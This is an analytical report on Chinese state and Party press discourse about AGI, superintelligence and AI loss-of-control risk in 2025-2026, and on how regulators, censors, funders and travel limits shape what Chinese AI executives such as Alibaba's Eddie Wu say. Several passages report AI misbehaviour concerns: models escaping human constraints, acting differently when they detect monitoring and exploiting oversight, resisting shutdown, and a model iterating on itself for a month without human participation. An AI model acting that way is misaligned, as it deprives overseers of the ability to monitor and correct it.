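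Zhong argues that European regulation is too strict and holds back innovation, while the American approach leaves too much to the market and pays too little attention to safety, so that AI may go "off the rails". Zhong cites the break-in as proof. The column asks the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology prudently and fit their models with guardrails. That request would apply to Chinese companies too, but the column names no Chinese company or incident. It shows that the Party's press had begun to discuss loss of control, at least when the AI was American.

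The same pattern appeared in September, when three researchers at Anthropic warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The *Global Times* reported their warning, and the Guangming website reposted the article. Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates it. Chinese readers could follow the argument about human extinction in official media, which presented it as news from the United States.

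### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

*Qiushi* printed the strongest warning in its issue of 16 November 2026, in an article titled *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战). It is signed Qing Yuan, which is probably another pen name. The article discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons before the sentence that drew attention. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, which might even threaten the survival of humanity.

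In English, "intelligence explosion" is an established term for AI improving itself faster and faster. The usual Chinese translation is 智能爆炸, whose last two characters mean an explosion, as of a bomb. *Qiushi* used 爆发, which can also mean an outbreak or a sudden surge. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers therefore take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The context favours the stronger meaning. Earlier in the article, Qing writes that AI can improve itself autonomously and that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution that ordinary tests can't predict. However, the article doesn't use the Chinese terms for AGI or superintelligence.

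Specialists differ on how much the sentence shows about policy. Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The more cautious reading in jacquesthibs's summary of reactions is that the journal was giving its own view rather than reflecting a change in policy.

Sheehan is right about the outlet, and comparing the article with Yang's June essay shows how far the Party's theoretical press had moved in five months. But on policy, the evidence better supports the cautious reading. Xi did not sign the article, and its quotations from him do not mention human survival. The warning is one sentence in a long text about international cooperation, much of it criticism of export controls and of small groups of countries that bypass the United Nations. The measures Qing lists for dealing with the danger come almost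 word for word from Xi's July speech.

On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version (2026) that kept the sentence about human survival. Editors had eleven days to reconsider the sentence, so it probably wasn't one writer's slip. But the page lists the same two editors as the Hugging Face column in July, so a small team interested in the subject may be responsible. Stronger evidence would be the same sentence in a speech by Xi, a Politburo summary or a State Council document.

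For company executives, the article's date matters more than its exact rank. People who speak publicly of AI threatening human survival have been able to quote the Party's theoretical journal in support only since 16 November 2026.

### Warning of danger without slowing down

By September, some American executives were drawing a different conclusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it was time for companies to slow, though not halt, the improvement of their models, according to a Bloomberg story of 12 September that the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) links to. Companies would find it hard to arrange a slowdown among themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, according to the Associated Press story "Lawsuit says Anthropic,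 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (September 2026). His argument came amid a wave of alarm inside the industry, which *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) connects with the resignation of a researcher, Jacob Coxon.

China's foreign ministry rejected American calls to slow AI development. Rao (2026) reported the rejection in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* on 14 September, a day after Chen's essay appeared. According to InternetUA, there is no sign that anyone coordinated the essay's timing with the American calls.

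The refusal is consistent with almost everything officials and the Party press published on AI risk during the year:

| Date (2026) | Text | Author and standing | AI escaping human control | Slower development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | *People's Daily* dialogue | Zeng Yi, academic | Yes, from superintelligence | Yes, "a bit" |
| 17 July | World AI Conference speech | Xi Jinping, general secretary | Yes, AI must stay under human control | No |
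| 24 July | *Qiushi* website column | Zhong Yan, probably a pen name | Yes, a real risk | No |
| 13 September | *China Cyberspace* essay | Chen Yixin, minister | No heading for it | No |
| 16 November | *Qiushi* article | Qing Yuan, probably a pen name | Yes, with a threat to human survival | No |

Zhong states the general position most directly, arguing that the answer to AI's risks is to speed up governance while continuing to develop and use the technology, never to refuse it. Qing goes into more detail, complaining that international talks on a single technical standard can take years while the technology changes constantly, and proposing to speed up governance with better tools for detecting risks, tracing software flaws and spotting deepfakes. Supporters of a slowdown also see governance lagging behind the technology, but they would slow development to give governance time to catch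 up.

Chen also treats falling behind as a danger. His fourth risk is that countries leading in AI theory, models and computing power use that lead to hold others back, through entity lists, technology controls, monopolised standards and closed ecosystems. A slowdown would not remove this risk and might make it worse. An official who thinks this way could easily see a proposal to slow down from the head of a leading American company as an attempt to preserve an American lead. That is an inference from Chen's essay, and the foreign ministry may have had other reasons. But Chen's concern about falling behind explains how he can write at length about AI's dangers and still begin by telling readers to seize the opportunity.

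Officials also care about AI's benefits. Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) sets Chen's warning beside the AI+ plan and concludes that China intends to advance on all fronts despite its concerns. The State Council has set targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices for 2027 and 2030. A general slowdown in AI development would make those targets harder to meet, but monitoring, testing and emergency plans wouldn't necessarily do so.

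Qing's own article exposes a weakness in Beijing's position. If ordinary tests can't predict what self-improving agents will be able to do, better monitoring may not warn anyone in time. Although such agents are the gravest danger in the article, Qing recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing lists joint risk assessment among the areas where distrust between the great powers has made progress difficult.

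Governments may be willing to agree on limits that don't slow AI development. Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

Some Chinese specialists already favour conditions that could delay particular systems. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an industry ministry centre, sets out one in *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?* (我们需要什么样的通用人工智能), an essay in the *Guangming Daily* of 5 November. Fan would first ask whether people can observe, trace and constrain what a general system does. He thinks that those chasing higher test scores and those calling for a "pause" are both asking the wrong question, because they argue about how capable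 AI should become. He argues that adding guardrails after a system is built won't be enough, since models may behave differently when they detect monitoring and can learn to exploit the oversight.

A developer who took Fan's condition seriously would have to hold back any system that failed it, though Fan doesn't call this a slowdown. Fang's rule that AI must not approve its own evolution would have a similar effect, because each round of self-improvement would have to wait for a person's approval.

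## How can the state influence what an executive says?

Unlike Party officials, the founders of private companies do not have to use the Party's wording, but the state can still penalize them for some statements and reward them for others. It licenses their chatbots, polices their advertising and share sales, censors the media that quote them, funds many of their companies, and decides whether some of them may travel abroad. Officials acquired most of these powers for other purposes, so it matters how they have used each one.

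### Rules on chatbots, advertising and share sales

The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued China's rules on generative AI in July 2023. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, because a public chatbot and the model behind it must pass a review. The first approvals came a month later, for Baidu's Ernie Bot and ten other models.

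The review covers what the model writes. For example, providers must stop it from calling for the overthrow of the state. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Neither the standard nor the 2023 rules cover what a founder says in an interview. The 2023 rules also exempt developers who don't offer their models to the public in China, so a laboratory that only did research towards AGI would not need approval.

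The approvals show that the state can keep a product off the market. They also give founders an indirect reason to be careful about what they say, because the agency that reviews their models is also China's main internet censor, and founders will need its cooperation again.

Advertising rules come closer to controlling vocabulary. The Advertising Law bans words such as "best" and "national-level", so it would prohibit a slogan calling a model the best in the world. The law is harder to apply to a stated ambition to build AGI, because that is not a claim about a product on sale.

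The clearest case of officials removing an ambitious AI term comes from the car industry. In April 2025, weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, the industry ministry told about 60 carmaker representatives at a meeting to stop advertising systems that only assist a driver as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". The case shows that a ministry can change an industry's marketing language in one meeting. But the ministry was worried about customers trusting the car too much, and its order applied to advertisements, so executives could still say they hoped to build a driverless car.

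Companies can be fined up to 10 million yuan under China's securities rules for a false or misleading disclosure. When ChatGPT set off a rally in Chinese AI shares in early 2023, the Shenzhen Stock Exchange asked Hanwang Technology, which makes handwriting-recognition software, whether it was using a popular topic to push up its share price. Listed companies therefore have good reason not to promise AGI by a particular date, though much the same is true of companies listed in New York.

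One securities rule does protect the state's reputation. Chinese companies that list abroad or in Hong Kong must file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission. Since March 2023, the rule has barred the banks and law firms working on these listings from distorting or disparaging China's laws, policies, business environment or courts in their documents. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both name AGI as a goal, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so the regulator does not treat this ambition as a reason to stop a share sale. But the rule would make it difficult to criticise Beijing's AI policy in a prospectus.

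### Censorship

Censors can block a statement or cut the speaker off from their audience. In June 2023 the social media platform Weibo blocked three finance writers from posting, including Wu Xiaobo, one of China's best-known business authors. Weibo accused them of smearing the stock market and spreading negative information, such as hype about unemployment.

The case shows that even an established commentator can lose a platform for being pessimistic about the economy. It suggests that an executive would take a bigger risk by predicting mass unemployment from AI than by promising AGI. Chinese media have printed founders' remarks about AGI for years, which would be unlikely if censors banned the subject.

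Censorship also affects the tools that AI companies use. MERICS reports that China restricted access to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in October 2023. Chinese developers were unhappy and looked for alternatives. The episode shows that officials will put control of information ahead of the industry's convenience, but it is weak evidence of what founders may discuss.

### Money, computing power and customers

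The state also has large rewards to offer companies. According to MERICS, a 60-billion-yuan state-backed venture fund for AI started in January 2025, and by March the government was preparing a 1-trillion-yuan fund for advanced technology. Cities also offer support. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in computing vouchers, which cover part of what companies pay to rent processing power. Yu also lists tax breaks for makers of Chinese chips and a national programme, launched in 2022, that has put data centres in western provinces where land and electricity are cheap.

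This support can influence language without anyone giving an order. A company that applies for a grant has to explain how its project serves the programme's aims. If the programme implements the AI+ plan, the application will be about hospitals, factories or schools, and the company may well use the same description on its website and in its founder's speeches. Procurement has a similar effect, because a state hospital buys software to solve a problem it has now.

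Zhipu's funding shows the limits of this influence. In March 2025 the company raised about 1.8 billion yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Zhipu had named AGI as its goal for years, so a company can keep that ambition and still receive public money. The funding doesn't show how Zhipu presented itself to the three cities, which may have cared more about local jobs and customers than about AGI.

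Some funding gives applicants an incentive to use the funder's terms, which differ between levels of government. Entrants to Anhui's subsidised contest for 通用人工智能, for example, had good reason to put that term in their applications.

Beijing can block foreign investment more easily than it can replace it. In *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal shows how far*, Gordon (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials were considering a rule requiring AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment. Moonshot and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had already received warnings. A start-up that loses access to American investors depends more on Chinese ones, many of them connected to the state.

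### Invitations from leaders

On 17 February 2025 Xi held a symposium with private entrepreneurs in Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was in the audience, as were Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Six entrepreneurs spoke, including Ren but not Liang. Liang had spoken four weeks earlier at a smaller meeting with the premier, Li Qiang.

Xi asked the entrepreneurs to serve the country, concentrate on development, obey the law and help others become prosperous. Companies could easily repeat this language, and an executive who had just attended had an obvious reason to do so. State television showed who was there and where they sat, so investors could also see who was missing. Baidu's shares fell sharply in Hong Kong that day, after Robin Li did not appear in the footage.

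Before he was invited to meet Xi, Liang had told Chinese reporters that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and this did not disqualify him. Xi may not have approved of the goal, since DeepSeek's success with a cheap model was reason enough to invite him. It is also unclear whether the meeting changed what Liang says in public, because he rarely gave interviews before or after it.

### Travel limits

The authorities also control some AI staff's foreign travel. In 2025, they told leading founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not ban such trips, according to the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, published on 26 May 2026, reports that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval before any trip abroad. Some engineers previously only had to report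 their plans.

Universities, nuclear laboratories and state companies have worked under such limits for years, but the government rarely extends them to private companies. Officials choose whom to restrict by how important they think a person is to the country, as well as by rank and employer. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry answered Bloomberg's questions.

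In September the authorities began requiring the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives to get approval to travel as well, even for short trips, according to a later Bloomberg report summarised by Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site. This is not a complete ban, and it may not apply to every family.

Meanwhile, the State Council wrote a broader power into law with a regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) presented it mainly as a measure on travel safety and paperwork, and did not mention technology. Sinocism's unofficial translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives the full text. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may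 endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Under Article 6, officials don't have to give the person reasons if doing so could affect national security.

The regulation doesn't explain the approvals that Bloomberg described. 宋 and 管, two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that it adds no general requirement to get permission before leaving China. An engineer who has broken no export rule should therefore be free to leave as far as the regulation is concerned. The approval system must rest on some other authority or on informal instructions. The Cyberspace Administration has tried to calm public concern by saying that the new rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity and not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block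 citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

The stated purpose of the travel limits in all these reports is to keep technology and expertise in China. None of the reports describes an official refusing a trip because of something the traveller had said. The limits probably affect speech anyway. A founder who can't easily fly to San Francisco or London has fewer chances to speak to foreign audiences, and one who needs permission for a family holiday has a personal reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it.

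### Manus and Meta's bid

Manus is the best-documented case of the state using these powers against AI founders. Its parent company started in Beijing and became famous in early 2025 for an AI agent its founders called "truly autonomous". The company moved its office to Singapore that July. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more and that the start-up would close its operations in China.

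In March 2026, the NDRC, the state planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Both men were living in Singapore at the time. They could still travel within China, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

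On 27 April the NDRC blocked Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the two companies to undo it, although Manus's staff had already joined Meta and its investors had been paid. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). Within days the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the travel ban. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 added that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, and that Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder (*中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*).

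The government has since made it harder for other companies to follow Manus. Under outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July, sending technical staff abroad or training people across borders can count as exporting technology, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*中国对外投资规则迎来新变化*, 2026). A founder who moves engineers to Singapore without a licence might therefore break an export rule, which can lead to an exit ban under the September regulation. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for trade security, notes that the regulation provides a clear legal basis for the kind of exit ban Manus's chief executive had already faced.

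The Manus case shows that the state can confine founders to the country within weeks and reverse a completed deal, even after the company has moved abroad. Officials objected to the loss of technology and talent, and there is no sign that they minded what the company said, including its promise of a "truly autonomous" agent. Bloomberg's sources say the wider travel limits are not necessarily connected with Manus. But other founders can see that an office in Singapore no longer protects them from Beijing, which may make them more careful in general.

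### Jack Ma's speech

The standard example of the consequences public criticism can have is older and comes from finance. On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma spoke at a conference in Shanghai attended by senior officials. Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, was due to hold the largest share sale in history twelve days later, worth about $34 billion. Ma accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops because they lent only against collateral. He compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a club for old people, and complained that regulators were applying yesterday's methods to the future.

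On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Ma, who had been a frequent public speaker, did not appear in public again until January. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

Like most accounts, Gordon's treats the halted listing as a response to the speech. The timing supports this, because the securities regulator had given the sale final approval only three days before Ma spoke. But regulators had serious concerns about Ant's business. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans and kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks carried most of the risk. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published draft rules that would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of such loans. They might eventually have restrained Ant anyway, but the speech probably explains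 why they acted so suddenly and publicly.

Gordon pairs the case with that of Didi, the ride-hailing company. In 2021 officials announced a data investigation days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and the company eventually had to delist. Didi's founder had not given a provocative speech, so keeping quiet did not protect a company that ignored what regulators wanted. Gordon writes that the two cases chilled China's technology industry for years.

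### How one case silences many companies

The Ma case could change other executives' behaviour without officials punishing a second founder. Executives could see the consequences but couldn't tell exactly what had caused them, which might have been the mockery, the audience, the timing or Ant's size. An executive who doesn't know exactly what is off limits will avoid anything that might be. The American scholar Perry Link described this effect in 2002, comparing China's censorship to an anaconda in a chandelier that rarely moves but makes everyone below adjust what they do.

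The possible losses are also much larger than the gains. If a founder thinks a provocative speech has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sinking a $34 billion share sale, the speech's expected cost is $34 million. Few speeches are worth that much to a company. Press officers, lawyers and investors can make the same calculation, and they will advise the founder to leave out the risky paragraph.

In May 2021, Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, posted a Tang dynasty poem about an emperor who burned books. Many readers took it as criticism of the government, which was already investigating the food-delivery company. Investors had become so sensitive to such criticism that Meituan's shares fell heavily before any official commented publicly. Wang deleted the post and said he had been thinking about business competitors.

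Several of today's AI founders began their companies while these events were recent. Yan Junjie founded MiniMax in late 2021, and in 2023 Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot and Liang founded DeepSeek. However, Ma had criticised the state's regulators to their faces, whereas a founder who announces a plan to build AGI criticises nobody and may even please officials who want China to lead in technology. Founders may have concluded from Ma's case only that they should not attack the government's rules on chips, censorship or travel, in which case they would still talk about their ambitions. Or they may have concluded that they should avoid any bold statement that officials had not already made.

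The warning has probably weakened with time. Ma sat in the front row at Xi's symposium in February 2025, and Gordon credits the success of DeepSeek and Manus with helping to end the chill. Anticipatory self-censorship is very hard to measure because what an executive decides not to say leaves no record. The best available evidence is indirect, such as a founder changing topics after a new policy or speaking more freely to foreign audiences than to Chinese ones.

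### Is there an instruction not to mention AGI?

No known instruction forbids or discourages talk of AGI or superintelligence. The regulations on chatbots, advertising, share sales and travel contain no such ban, and no such order to editors or companies is known to have leaked. The nearest thing to discouragement is a remark by Xi in July 2025, when he asked whether every province needed to build industries in AI, computing power and electric cars. He was complaining about wasteful investment by local officials, not about what founders say.

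State institutions use the term for AGI themselves. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software set up a centre for AGI software in 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The *People's Daily* used "superintelligence" in a headline in January 2026, and the Five-Year Plan, with its clause on AGI, followed two months later. It would be odd for officials to forbid companies to use a word that their own planners and newspapers use.

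The lack of evidence for an order telling every AI company to avoid "AGI" is some reason to doubt that one exists, because comparable instructions have become public. Reporters learned almost immediately that the industry ministry had told carmakers to drop the term "autonomous driving". In January 2021, weeks after the competition regulator began investigating Alibaba, the Financial Times reported that propaganda officials had told Chinese media to keep to the official line on the investigation. Journalists have also uncovered private warnings to AI companies about American investors and travel to the United States. An order to every AI company would have to reach hundreds of people, and at least one of them would probably have made it public.

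An official could still have privately advised a founder to talk less about superintelligence, and the public might never have found out. Chinese regulators often give "window guidance" (窗口指导), informal advice in person or by telephone that leaves no document. An instruction from the last few months may also not be public yet.

Executives may feel pressure even if no such instruction exists. Companies may copy the language of the AI+ plan because it helps them win grants, or avoid a subject because of what happened to Ma. An executive's silence about AGI is therefore not evidence of a ban. Proof of a ban would have to come from a leaked notice, or from a current or former employee describing what officials said.

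## How do executives fit AGI into the language of application?

In August 2025, the State Council published an AI+ plan that does not mention AGI. A month later, on 24 September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, opened Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou with a speech about superintelligence. He called AGI all but certain and treated it as a stage on the way to superintelligence. But much of the speech was about software, factories and data centres, which the plan also promotes, so it shows how an executive can combine talk of AGI with the language of application.

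### Wu's three stages

Wu used AGI and superintelligence, which he called ASI, in their usual senses, and added that ASI would be able to improve itself. In the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he says that achieving AGI "now appears inevitable". In the firmer Chinese wording that 李 reports in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, AGI is a 确定性事件 ("certain event").

李 also reports that Alibaba's ultimate goal is ASI. That statement isn't in the transcript, where Wu says that AI will move toward ASI and that Alibaba's spending will help "welcome the era of ASI". The stronger claim may come from the company's publicity, but either way Wu was telling customers that Alibaba was preparing for superintelligence.

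He described three stages:

- **Emergence of intelligence, or "learning from humans".** The internet had put nearly all human knowledge into digital form. By training on it, large models learned to hold conversations and reason in several steps.
- **Autonomous action, or "assisting humans".** People set a goal, and the AI breaks it into tasks and uses software or devices to carry them out. Wu placed the industry here. Today's agents mostly handle short, standard tasks, so he called better coding ability a necessary step towards AGI.
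- **Self-iteration, or "surpassing humans".** AI learns directly from the physical world and begins to improve itself.

Wu illustrated the last stage with the example of a carmaker. A chief executive planning next year's car relies on second-hand information from customer surveys and internal meetings. An AI with access to all the data from the vehicles could design a far better one, he argued. AI models would then build their own training infrastructure, improve their data and upgrade their own architecture. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable successors, although Wu didn't use that term in 2025. After this "singularity", he expected progress to become faster than people can imagine.

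The rest of the speech was closer to a sales pitch. Wu predicted that large models would become the next operating system and that a "super AI cloud" would be the next computer, with perhaps five or six of them worldwide. Alibaba was spending 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years, "with more to follow", and expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

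In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a guest column for ChinaTalk, Afra describes Wu's 2025 speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company seriously promoted superintelligence. Afra contrasts it with the cautious language that large companies adopted after Jack Ma's speech in 2020. Superintelligence was new in Wu's 2025 speech, but he was already talking about AGI before the AI+ plan existed. At the same conference in 2024, he said the world was still in the early stages of an "AGI transformation", as Geopolitechs reported.

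### The keynote beside the AI+ plan

The table compares Wu's main claims with what the State Council had written a month earlier.

| Subject | Wu, 24 September 2025 | AI+ plan, August 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | "New waves of productivity" take society to a new stage | "Revolutionary leaps for productive forces" | Very close |
| Agents | One day, more agents and robots than people | Agents and smart devices above 90% penetration by 2030 | Same direction, but Wu goes further |
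| Open source | Qwen as the "Android" of the AI era | Internationally influential open-source projects | Very close |
| Computing power | Five or six giant clouds worldwide | Very large computing clusters; cloud services accessible to all | Close on scale, but not on concentration |
| Science | ASI creates "super scientists" | AI speeds up major discoveries "from zero to one" | Wu goes further |
| People and machines | AI eventually surpasses people | "Human-computer coordination" | Wu goes further |
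| Jobs | AGI removes 80% of routine work | Retraining, risk assessment and measures to reduce the impact | Wu leaves out the risk |
| Safety | Optimism about living with ASI | "Security and controllability", monitoring and emergency response | Wu leaves it out |

Wu also named software, finance, business and logistics, all of which the plan lists among the sectors where agents should spread. This overlap doesn't show that he was following the plan. He never mentioned it in the speech and used none of its best-known slogans, such as "AI+" or "new quality productive forces". Alibaba sells cloud computing, so its chief executive would want customers to use more agents whatever the State Council had written. The company announced its 380-billion-yuan programme in February 2025, six months before the plan appeared.

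Wu went furthest beyond the plan on the relation between people and machines. The State Council wants people and AI to work together in offices, classrooms and research, and even describes "human-computer symbiosis" in social governance. Wu's second stage fits this well, because people still set the goals. His third stage doesn't fit, because the plan supports new model architectures and better models but doesn't describe models that redesign themselves until they surpass people.

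The State Council and Wu also differ over who will own the technology. The State Council calls AI an "international public good", while Wu called it the most important commodity of the coming era and expected a handful of companies to supply it. A planner might accept both descriptions if Alibaba were one of the suppliers, but the market Wu forecast would be much better for Alibaba than for a small Chinese cloud company.

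Wu's biggest omission is how people would control a superintelligence. He asked how people would coexist with one and answered that Alibaba was optimistic, using the example of a programmer who gives one instruction in the evening and has a working system the next morning. He didn't explain how that programmer would stay in charge of an AI that rewrites itself. The plan has a separate heading on security, which covers opaque models, false answers and discrimination. It doesn't cover anything as extreme as losing control of a superintelligence, but Wu could easily have borrowed its language.

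Wu left "safe and controllable" out of his speech about machines surpassing people, though it would have been the easiest official phrase to add. If executives used the Party's wording mainly to protect themselves, such a speech would be an obvious place for it. Wu evidently didn't think he needed that protection at his own company's conference.

### The response, and a second speech in Wuzhen

Investors welcomed the speech. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, wrote in his introduction to Afra's column that Wu seemed sincere. But Schneider thought the best explanation for the new rhetoric was probably the jump in Alibaba's share price, which he linked to cloud growth and the company's spending plans.

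State-linked media were friendly too. 李's article appeared on Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times* group. It said the three stages gave the industry a road map, and it quoted foreign praise for Alibaba's new model. This was ordinary business coverage, not official approval, but editors clearly saw no problem with a Chinese company aiming to build AI that surpasses people. No official is known to have publicly endorsed or criticised the speech.

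The Jamestown Foundation cited Wu's words as a sign that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. But this treats an executive's opinion as the government's, and Wu was speaking for a company that sells cloud services. According to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), NBC News made the more modest claim that Alibaba's new language challenges the common belief that China cares only about practical uses of AI. That claim is right about Chinese companies.

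Wu's next big speech is stronger evidence of official tolerance, because officials gave him the platform. On 7 November 2025, six weeks after the Hangzhou speech, he talked about superintelligence again at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, an event the Chinese government created. He described the same three stages, according to an edited transcript, *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

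He changed several things for this audience. Near the start he cited the AI+ plan by name and said he was confident that China could reach its goal for 2035. He said that surpassing humans "remains far in the future", whereas in Hangzhou he had said the path to ASI was becoming clearer. Much of the speech was about helping older people, children and people with disabilities to use AI, and he described a contest for projects on rural education and autism. He also promised a "secure" future, without explaining what would make it secure.

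The different audience explains the change in Wu's language better than a change of mind about superintelligence, which is unlikely in six weeks. At a government-backed event, he justified his company's work with the State Council's plan and described superintelligence as more distant, but he still mentioned it. This is the clearest sign in Wu's case that an official setting affects how an executive talks about AGI. However, this is only one pair of speeches, and the second was shorter, so the details are limited evidence.

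### Did Wu still use the words in 2026?

The theme of Wu's next Apsara keynote, on 22 September 2026, was "machine thinking". He estimated that machines do less than 3% of the world's thinking today but will eventually do more than 1,000 times as much as people. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that he compared this with the Industrial Revolution. He said machines already do 99.9% of physical work and that he expects them to do 99.9% of cognitive work too. Top-level thinking would then stop being a luxury and become a commodity that companies can buy in any quantity.

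Neither Yicai's report nor the Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *阿里吴泳铭：未来机器思考总量将达到人类的1000倍以上*, uses the terms AGI or ASI. Both give more attention to models, chips and the cloud, the three products Wu called the pillars of the new era. Chinese reporters noticed the difference from the year before. 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) begins by setting Wu's 2025 prediction of ASI beside his new claim that intelligence is becoming a commodity.

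But Alibaba hadn't given up on superintelligence. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026), which covers the conference for the technology site DoNews, says that future Qwen models should handle longer and more complex tasks and "move toward ASI". It also describes recursive self-improvement as Alibaba's route to superintelligence. That description appears in a passage about Wu's view of models, but it isn't clear that the words are his own.

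The same article gives the example of Qwen3.8-Max, which worked on improving itself for more than a month with no human participation. It set up its own training process, made training data, designed experiments, looked for its own defects, and completed 33 useful rounds of changes. Together with other training methods, this raised its score on an independent index from 40 to 45. In 2025 Wu had placed this kind of work in his third stage, which leads to AI surpassing people. A year later Alibaba was presenting an early version of it as a product feature.

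There is little evidence of how Wu himself used "AGI" in 2026. HKU's glossary entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧* illustrates the term with a sentence from a 21 May *South China Morning Post* article about Alibaba, "we stand at a critical inflection point" in AGI's development, but doesn't name the speaker. By November, Wu was talking to investors mainly about Chinese-made computing power and cloud revenue, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

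Superintelligence could still be discussed publicly. In August, a month before the keynote, the Shanghai news service Yicai Global published *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), an opinion piece by a university researcher and an AI commentator. It discusses self-improving AI and systems that resist being shut down, and says that leading companies around the world are shifting their focus from AGI to ASI.

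### Executives who speak mainly of use

Most of the executives the press quoted when the AI+ plan came out didn't mention AGI. In *Chinese AI Stocks Jump After China Issues Guideline* (Liu and Lv, 2025), Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said that 2024 had been the year of large language models, that 2025 was the year of agents, and that the plan strongly supported agents. In the same report, Lenovo's chairman, Yang Yuanqing, called collaboration between people and machines the new normal in companies. Gao Lingyan, a vice-president of the AI company AInnovation, expected agents to help manufacturers upgrade their software and equipment.

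The state-owned newspaper *China Daily* collected similar comments in *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Zhou Yunjie, who heads the appliance maker Haier, predicts that household robots with AI models will bring new growth to consumer electronics. Cui Jingyi of Aveva China, which sells industrial software, says China is becoming the market with the most extensive use of AI in the world.

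These endorsements are weak evidence that the plan discouraged talk of AGI. Journalists had asked for reactions to a document about using AI, and most of the people they quoted run businesses that apply AI to something else. Haier has no laboratory trying to build AGI, so its chairman had no such ambition to hide. The executives also had commercial reasons to be enthusiastic. Liu and Lv report that shares in two AI software companies rose by the 10% daily limit after the plan appeared, although shares in several other companies fell back after early gains.

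Robin Li of Baidu, which builds large models, argued at the World AI Conference in July 2024 that a foundation model is worthless without applications, whether open or closed. In Paris that May, he had said that AGI was probably more than ten years away. He made both statements more than a year before the AI+ plan, so the plan can't have caused them. Li could use the State Council's language of application in 2025 without changing his position.

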